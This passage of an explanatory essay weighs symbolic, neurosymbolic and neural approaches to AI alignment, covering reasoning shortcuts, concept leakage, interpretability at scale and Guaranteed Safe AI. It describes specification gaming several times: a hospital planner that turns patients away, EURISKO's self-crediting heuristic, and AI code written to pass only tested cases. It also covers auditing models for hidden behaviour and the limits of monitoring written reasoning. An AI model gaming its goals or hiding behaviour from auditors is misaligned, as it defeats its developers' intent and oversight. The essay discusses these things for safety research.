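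Digit puzzles might exaggerate the problem, so the team also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes. It had to choose among four actions using 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The table gives its average F1 scores when trained on correct actions alone and with two kinds of extra help.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
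| With a penalty for using some symbol values much more than others | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

When trained on actions alone, the system sometimes used a single combination of symbols for every scene that called for a certain action. Training with labelled concepts raised its concept score by about 21 points but lowered its action score by about 3, so developers who care only about driving performance have a reason not to use them. Even with labels, the concept score was only about 60. Much of the remaining error probably comes from ordinary difficulty in recognising things, or from faulty labels, rather than from shortcuts. For example, people had marked many left-turn scenes as lacking the concepts that justify the turn, and labelling did not fix the problem.

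### What it takes to remove a shortcut

Combining the network with the rules differently does not remove the problem. According to Marconato and colleagues, all the systems they consider have the same shortcuts whenever the network is certain of its symbols, because they all then apply the same rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", so swapping the two symbols does not change the rule's result. Ruling out simple swaps may not be enough, since the paper constructs a case where shortcuts remain in longer cycles, such as 1 standing for 2, 2 for 3 and 3 for 1.

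Giving the system a second task can break the symmetry. When Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add digits from a small set of examples, the concept scores were close to zero. When the systems had to multiply the same digits as well, the scores rose to between 98 and 100. Two numbers with sum *s* and product *p* are the solutions of

*t*² − *st* + *p* = 0

so the two answers together determine both numbers, except for their order.

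The same approach would help with the ambulance. Suppose its network were trained from the start on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, and were always told which one applied. With only a red light, the ambulance would have to stop normally but go in an emergency, and only the correct combination of symbols produces both actions. It would have to stop under both rules in the two kinds of scene with a pedestrian, so the network could still represent each as "pedestrian only" or "both". That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 of the original 27 mappings, none of them dangerous under either rule. But developers would have to think of the emergency rule before training, and a later rule might distinguish between the two kinds of pedestrian scene.

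Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but a few labels may not be enough. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, concept labels alone left the scores for the digits at 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. When the team also made the network reconstruct the image from its symbols and penalised uneven use of them, the scores reached 96.2, 47.2 and 98.5. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) make better use of scarce labels by having the system consider how similar each new input is to a handful of labelled examples. They report significant improvements in the learned concepts, both on digit puzzles with few labels and on the real driving data.

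Developers who cannot remove a shortcut can try to make it visible to users. Marconato and colleagues describe combining several networks that may have learned different shortcuts. When shown a pedestrian, the combination might put half of its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only". It would still give stopping a probability of 100%, because both mean stop, but users could see from the even split that they should not rely on either symbol for anything else.

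Explicit rules also let developers count the possible shortcuts before training, which they cannot do with an ordinary neural network. Developers can then change the tasks, the data or the network's design until the count is zero. Marconato and colleagues prove, under three assumptions, that when this count is zero, a system that fits unlimited data perfectly must have learned the intended symbols. The assumptions are that each input has one true combination of concepts, that each combination leads to one decision, and that a system cannot do just as well by spreading its probability over combinations that lead to different decisions.

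This result goes against one of Wentworth's claims, that people are no better at checking symbols in a structured system. With a short list of symbols and a known rule, people can sometimes prove that the labels are right. The proof applies only to the kinds of scene that occur in training, and it needs a complete list of the concepts that matter.

A list of labelled examples would be hard to write for the concepts that matter most in alignment. People can label pedestrians quickly and mostly agree about them, but they often disagree about what is harmful, and a good deception is by definition hard to recognise. Suppose an assistant must refuse any request that is harmful or illegal, and its developers later relax the rule on illegal requests so that it can help people who live under unjust laws. If the symbol labelled "illegal" actually represented harm, and the one labelled "harmful" represented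 illegality, the assistant would start helping with legal but harmful requests. Labelled examples are just as useful for an ordinary network, since researchers can use them to test whether some part of it responds to harm, and their methods for doing so are improving.

### Labels that carry extra information

Some systems learn from labelled concepts from the beginning. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and a second part predicts the answer from that list. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train them. Developers can train the two parts independently, giving the second part the true concept labels, train the first part and then train the second on its predictions, or train both at once. In the last two methods, the second part learns from the first part's predictions. If these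 are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, they can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose that two species of bird are equally common and both have red wings. The true answer to "does it have red wings?" is always yes, so it gives no information about the species. But the first part might output 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the second part could learn to tell them apart by the difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

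*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the model's version of it, *Y* is the answer, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, *I*(*C*; *Y*) is 0 bits and *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) is 1 bit, enough to settle which of the two species it is. Someone reading the model would conclude that it had identified the bird by its red wings, which is impossible.

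Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would solve the problem in this example. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. For instance, a model with many concepts could wrongly mark an unimportant one "yes" to pass along other information.

Leakage also makes it harder to correct a model. One attraction of a concept bottleneck is that a person can overrule a mistaken concept and have the model recompute its answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage undermines such interventions as well as interpretability. In the example, an expert who changed 0.91 to 1 because the wings are definitely red could change the model's answer to the wrong species.

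Some designs deliberately let information bypass the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* lists several that give the second part of the model an unrestricted representation of the input as well as the named concepts. On the driving data, Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a model that learned unnamed concepts alongside the named ones. This model scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for named concepts, slightly better on both than DeepProbLog with labelled concepts, but any of its actions might have depended on an unnamed concept.

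A model can have a low leakage score because its concepts play no part in its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version with probabilistic concepts had the highest score, 0.108. A design called ECBM had the lowest, 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run of each design.

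*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test similar to Wentworth's random strings. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a sparrow might be labelled with a gull's concepts, and retrained each model. The shuffled labels carried no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts the answer well must be using its concepts to pass along information that their names do not describe.

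In a second test, the researchers replaced a model's predicted concepts with the true ones. This should help a model that relies on what the concepts mean and harm one that relies on extra information in their values. The LF-CBM design leaked strongly because its second part reads information about the answer from the exact strength of each concept. The researchers' own design, LC-CBM, showed no sign of leakage in either test, even though it also models how the concepts depend on each other, which could have been another source of leakage.

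## How readable symbolic and neural systems are at large scale

Even a system whose labels are all accurate can have too many parts for anyone to understand. People can read ten rules in a few minutes, but a rule-based system that could do the work of a language model would need far more. The case for explicit structure therefore depends on how readable it remains at large scale, and on how much of a neural network people can now read.

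### What size does to rules

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several abilities that people lump together as "interpretability". People can simulate a model if they can take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. They can understand its parts if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one question in a medical program might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. They can explain a model afterwards by saying something useful about an output without showing how the model produced it, such as by pointing to similar past cases. People explain their own decisions this way, although nobody can read those decisions from their brains. Lipton considers it an open question how anyone could prove that such an explanation is correct and not merely soothing.

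A small set of rules easily passes the test of simulation. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A full tree with 4 questions per case contains 15 in total and fits on a page, while one with 12 per case contains 4,095. At ten seconds a question, a person could follow one case through the larger tree in two minutes but would need more than 11 hours to read the whole tree. Developers often average the answers of many trees. With 500 of the larger trees, a person would need nearly 17 hours to work out one answer and almost three working years to read them all.

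A neural network takes far longer to work through by hand. A language model with 6.9 billion weights does about one multiplication per weight for each token, so at ten seconds a multiplication, a person would need about 2,200 years without a break to work out a single token. But most people would also find 17 hours per answer unreasonable for an ensemble. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that rules can each be simple and still be too numerous for anyone to work out the decision in their head. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simple enough to simulate. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

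Rules keep more of their advantage when the aim is to understand individual parts of a system. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The data showed this pattern only because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers the risk" written as a rule could object to it without reading any other rule.

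But many mistakes involve more than one rule. At a minute each, a person could read 10,000 rules in about a month, but checking the nearly 50 million pairs they form would take more than 400 working years at the same speed. Software can search for pairs that directly contradict each other, but it can't find pairs whose combined effect people would dislike unless someone has specified what counts as a bad effect. The meaning of one part of a model can also depend on the others. In Lipton's example, a model may link flu vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

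A large symbolic system can still show how it reached a particular conclusion, as Cyc does. This helps when someone wants to know why the system did something, but it helps less with predicting what the system will do in a situation nobody has tried.

### What people do with a transparent model

Reading a model contributes to safety only if readers notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether they notice. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, while others saw only the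 prediction. All versions predicted the same price for typical apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model's numbers were the best at guessing what it would predict (*p* < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (*p* = 0.5), even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They should have followed the predictions more closely, since on average participants would have done better by copying the model.

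The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the $350,000 had the information they needed to object, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box (*p* = 0.003). On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they also estimated the sale price less accurately than the black-box group (*p* < 0.001), and people who had no model did better than those who had one. These results held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

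People who could see all eight numbers were the worst at predicting what the model would do, even compared with people who saw no numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result. They suspected that the detail overwhelmed people, and two further experiments supported this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw its numbers were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the numbers essentially disappeared.

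The participants were members of the public paid at most $2.50 for a short task, so engineers with months to study a system might do much better. But the participants struggled with a model of only eight numbers, and a large structured system would have far more. Its auditors would need tools for finding unusual cases, and those tools would be just as useful for auditing a neural network.

### Networks trained to be readable

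A neural network is made up of neurons, each of which combines many numbers into one, called an activation. Neurons have a reputation for being unreadable because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by giving each neuron very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest connection weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in their sparsest networks.

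The team trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the network relied on it.

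The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. When the quoted text has to end, the network copies the second neuron's value from the position where the first neuron detected the opening mark, and this value determines which closing mark it produces.

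Another circuit determines whether the network closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network closes both. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and their tests confirmed it. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Here, unlike in the apartment experiments, understanding the parts helped people find an error, although specialists needed about a day to work out each circuit.

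The team studied only three circuits this closely and chose them because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time. This was not true of an ordinary network tested for comparison.

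A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary network of similar ability. At that rate, matching the models that Tice and colleagues trained for about $35,000 each would cost between $3.5 million and $35 million. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep sparse networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

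The researchers suggest using a sparse network to study an ordinary one instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse network together with translators that converted its activations into those of an ordinary network and back. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. A sparse network trained only on cases of deception might similarly help people study deception in a leading model, but the researchers did not test this.

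### Reading ordinary networks

Ordinary networks may also be more readable than researchers thought. In 2019, Nick Cammarata helped make the case that they were tangled, meaning that a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If that was right, researchers had to untangle the network before they could study it, usually by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

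In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a Newsroom America report (2026) on the essay. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after he made standard improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data.

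He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron, so the figure does not apply to whole neurons. Another 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from a common origin. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

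In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and different models account for some of the increase to 90 per cent, but a different standard may also contribute. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job.

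Critics object more to the essay's conclusion than to its count. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. His figure and the essay's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

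Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short written descriptions capture what neurons do in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the team switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activations from its description, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

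Predictions that are 95 per cent accurate are less useful for rare events. Suppose a neuron responds to deception in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions from its description are right 95 per cent of the time whether or not it fires. Among 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. A developer would do better to watch the neuron itself, but this example shows how much a good description can leave out.

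In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model write "John" for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

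Neurons may also be no worse for analyzing a model than the units researchers built to replace them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe a model's computations as compactly with neurons as with the units of a sparse autoencoder.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

A network of readable neurons can still be too big to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the part of the model they tested raised its prediction penalty by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9 per cent increase as the limit for 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times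 as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary networks tested, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

A person who spent ten seconds on each description would need about 20 working weeks to read about the neurons involved in a single token of the largest Gemma model. Fewer neurons could explain a particular answer, since a circuit for one task needs to reproduce only that task. Even so, a network can become proportionally cleaner while the amount to read keeps growing, as it does with rule-based systems.

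The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied weights that connect two readable parts of a network but are irrelevant or even harmful to what it does. Such a weight can be large and look meaningful even though the two parts are never active together, so someone who read it as a rule would describe behaviour that never happens. A symbolic system can also contain unused rules, but a reader can at least tell what each one would do if its conditions were met.

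Knowledge in a neural model is also spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so people may be able to read how the model recalls the fact. But they will not be able to look it up in one place and edit it, as they can in a knowledge base.

### Whether the gap is closing

Readable systems do not always perform worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones for some decisions. The changes that made InceptionV1 readable were meant to help networks like it learn. Gao and colleagues found that, among sparse networks with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones were both more capable and more readable. But readability and performance conflict when developers force a network of a given size to be simpler. Setting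 more of its weights to zero made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse.

The gap in readability between symbolic and neural systems is narrowing, but unevenly. As symbolic systems grow, people can no longer simulate them or check how all their rules interact, and adding any neural component raises again the question of what the symbols mean. People have become better at understanding neural networks, but mainly at the level of their parts. They still can't simulate the networks, and their descriptions of neurons are approximations that need testing. A purely symbolic system acts only on the rules it contains, so a record of the rules it used fully explains how it reached a conclusion. Nobody can yet explain a leading language model's answer that completely.

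Developers may be able to catch a particular kind of misconduct without fully understanding a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour. They tested models with emergent misalignment and models that had undergone subliminal learning, where reading the training data might reveal nothing. Neurons were also about as good as trained methods for steering a model, but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

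Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction, from trying to fully understand how networks work to prioritizing research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

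## Whether explicit goals, rules and proofs settle what a system aims at

People can learn what a system aims at by reading it, but someone still has to choose its aims and build them in. Writing the goal explicitly removes one uncertainty from this process. Developers of a language model reward good behaviour and hope that the right aims result, whereas a planner pursues the goal written into it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that an AI system may not adopt the intended goal even when its developers have specified it correctly. A planner that reads its goal from a file avoids this problem, provided that its symbols mean what their labels suggest, but its developers still have to put the right goal in the file.

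### Why written goals worried early alignment writers

Many early writers on the dangers of advanced AI imagined a logical system with everything coded explicitly, which would follow its goal exactly as written and ignore what its programmers had meant. They could not find a way to write down human values without leaving loopholes, and became pessimistic about alignment as a whole.

A hospital might tell a planner to minimise the number of emergency patients who wait more than four hours. The planner could bring in more nurses, but it could also turn ambulances away or send people home just before the four hours are up. Turning patients away would be specification gaming, because it would meet the target as written but defeat its purpose. The planner might predict that the managers will be appalled, but its goal does not include their reaction.

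A better planner is more likely to exploit a flaw in its goal. If one possible plan in a million exploits a loophole and scores higher than any honest plan, a planner that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. A planner that compares ten million will almost certainly find it, and will choose it because it scores highest. So a goal that passes every test with a weak planner can still fail with a strong one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a system plans well.

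Language models weaken the early argument, because they could probably interpret the hospital's goal much as a nurse would. But relying on that interpretation gives up the exactness that made a written goal attractive. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide, and they put one written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI at level 2.

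Another approach is to leave the goal partly open. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the machine thinks that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of costing 20. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average. If it asks first, and the person vetoes the plan whenever it would do harm, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine therefore has a reason to accept correction, which a planner with a fixed goal lacks. That reason disappears once the machine is certain, rightly or wrongly, of what the person wants. The method also needs an accurate account of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

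### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

Specification gaming had already appeared in a symbolic program by the early 1980s. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. Lenat, who later led the Cyc project, had it store each concept as a unit with labelled slots for what kind of thing the concept was, who had created it, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For example, the worth of one weapon in a war game fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it.

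EURISKO's rules of thumb, called heuristics, were units too. They had their own scores, and they could create and modify other heuristics. At first every creator slot contained Lenat's name, but according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, more and more came to contain a heuristic's name.

One of EURISKO's heuristics then gained credit by listing itself as an author of other rules' successes. Lenat wanted to reward rules that made discoveries, but the program rewarded rules whose names were in the right slot. EURISKO used no neural network and no training on human writing, so specification gaming requires neither. Because its rules were explicit, a person could read this one and see what it was doing, but that helps only after such a rule has appeared and someone has thought to read it.

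A developer could move the scoring into code that the rules cannot change. EURISKO was unusually vulnerable to such changes because Lenat stored even its control procedure among the concepts it could modify. But a protected score, like LeCun's hard-wired cost, still has to reward the right thing.

EURISKO's greatest success also illustrates how hard it is to repair rules one at a time. It designed a fleet for a 1981 war-game tournament with over 100 pages of rules, and won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, which cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, but EURISKO found different combinations that the new rules allowed and won again in 1982. Lenat wanted it to win, so for him nothing had gone wrong. But developers who patch a goal after each unwelcome surprise are in much the same position as the organisers.

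### Correcting a network through extracted rules

If nobody can write a complete goal in advance, people might correct a system as they discover its mistakes. Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist, advocates a method for doing this called the neurosymbolic cycle, which he summed up in a December 2025 article as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". Developers train a network for a while, extract rules that describe what it has learned, then reason about those rules and revise them. They train the network to conform to the revised rules and start again.

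In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) tested GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, against logical rules. To find out how the network represented stripes, they showed it 150 images with stripes and 150 without, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. They did the same for the horse family. This let them use "striped" and "horse-like" as symbols in rules and calculate how far the network's behaviour agreed with each rule, from 0 for false to 1 for true. The rule that every striped member of the horse family is a zebra scored 0.98 over 3,000 images.

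The network therefore also labelled the quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, a zebra. The researchers imagined a user who wanted to change this, and added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. At first the network's outputs satisfied this rule to a degree of only 0.09, but five rounds of retraining raised the figure to 0.94. As the user wanted, the network changed its conclusion about the quagga and kept the concepts behind it. It now gave "zebra" a value of 0.08, while "striped member of the horse family" still got 0.97.

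But biologists classify the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's first answer was arguably right. The cycle makes a network conform to what a person writes, whether or not it is correct.

The scores can also mislead, because in logic a rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as true wherever A is false. A picture of a teapot, for example, satisfies every rule about striped horses. If only 60 of the 3,000 images had shown striped, horse-like animals, and the network had called none of them zebras, the first rule would still have scored 0.98 on a plain average.

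People who revise extracted rules also need to know how closely the rules reproduce the network's behaviour, which researchers call fidelity. At 99 per cent fidelity, a network that makes a million decisions a day would depart from the rules in 10,000 of them, perhaps mostly in the unusual cases that people most need to understand. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar "fidelity gap" in popular methods that explain a network's decision by fitting a simpler model to it afterwards.

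D'Avila Garcez calls rule extraction the main bottleneck of the cycle and a daunting task, "if not impossible", for networks as large as language models. The article suggests extracting rules from small parts of a network during training instead. That might work for a new kind of system, but it helps little with the models people already use.

Even a faithful and correct rule may not hold everywhere once it is back in the network. For example, if X is taller than Y, and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. A symbolic reasoner can apply this rule to towers of any height, including towers unlike any in the training data, but a network trained on the rule only approximates it. The retrained GoogLeNet might still call a quagga a zebra in poor light, or stop recognising zebras covered in brown mud. The scores for the new rule and one quagga can't exclude these failures. D'Avila Garcez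 hopes that repeated cycles will bring a network closer to the real world, but concedes that "there are no guarantees".

Earlier work applied the same method to fairness, which is closer to a question of values. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added fairness rules to networks that predict income, credit risk and reoffending. They report that the networks met standard measures of fairness and stayed about as accurate as the best alternatives. In the credit example, the rule required the network to predict default equally often for men and women in the same risk class. If the system checks this on averages, a network can satisfy the rule by predicting that 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women will default, even if it picks the right men and chooses the women at random. Most people would call that unfair to the women. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say that fairness and explanation are not enough for alignment,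 and leave privacy, autonomy and the avoidance of harm to future work.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some systems enforce a rule instead of only being trained on it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that assign zero probability to any output that breaks a rule. This can guarantee, for instance, that a language model follows a given grammar. A program can check grammar from the output alone, but whether an output will hurt someone depends on what happens next.

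Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, is meant to cover such effects. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. For an output *a*, a world model *M* and a specification *S*, the guarantee can take the form

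P(*S* is violated | *a*, *M*) ≤ δ

where δ is the risk that society is prepared to accept. With a full proof, δ is zero.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for DNA. The specification requires the AI to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic substance, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease. The verifier has to show that the risk from an order stays below a cautious limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million and a customer orders the gene for an enzyme used in washing powder. If the world model supports an upper bound of one in ten million on the risk, the company can make the DNA. If the protein is unfamiliar and the best available bound is one in a thousand, the company has to refuse, even though the protein may be harmless.

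Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower version, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification is little more than a list, and the world model mainly has to represent that the machine builds the sequence it receives. Proof has a clear advantage over testing here because a proof about the screening program can cover every possible stretch of 50 DNA letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, such stretches, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

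Each part can be weaker or stronger, as these examples from the paper's scales show.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written requirements for limited properties | A complete statement of everything people might want |
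| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Early alignment writers despaired of producing the strongest specification. Guaranteed Safe AI does not depend on it, because a developer can still prove something useful about a limited property.

Verifying what an AI produces is often far easier than verifying the AI itself. Guo and colleagues explain that the difficulty of verifying a neural network directly grows exponentially with its depth and width, which puts large language models out of reach unless researchers simplify them drastically. An AI might need an enormous search to find a program and a proof that the program is correct, but a few hundred lines of code can check the proof. People then need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model.

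### What developers had built by 2026

Formal verification, proving by computer that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, is much older than this proposal. About a decade ago, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS programme, which used verified software in real vehicles. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the programme's verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

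The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally planned to show that leading AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees as part of this plan.

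ARIA then cancelled its £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

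By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. For an older project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers have interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains work. Most of this work is unfinished, and the proofs it seeks concern software, hardware and industrial processes, not what a general-purpose assistant is trying to do.

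### What a proof leaves out

A proof holds only for the requirement and the world model as people wrote them. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement to return a list in alphabetical order, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. If people also require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program could meet both requirements and still send a copy of the list to a stranger.

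Proof does prevent a cruder kind of specification gaming. As Dalrymple pointed out in the interview with ARIA, an AI can pass a set of tests by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests, while a proof has to cover every case. The AI can still exploit whatever the requirement omits. AI is also getting much better at finding proofs, as the computer-checked mathematics of 2026 shows, so deciding what to prove is increasingly the hard part. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit very carefully.

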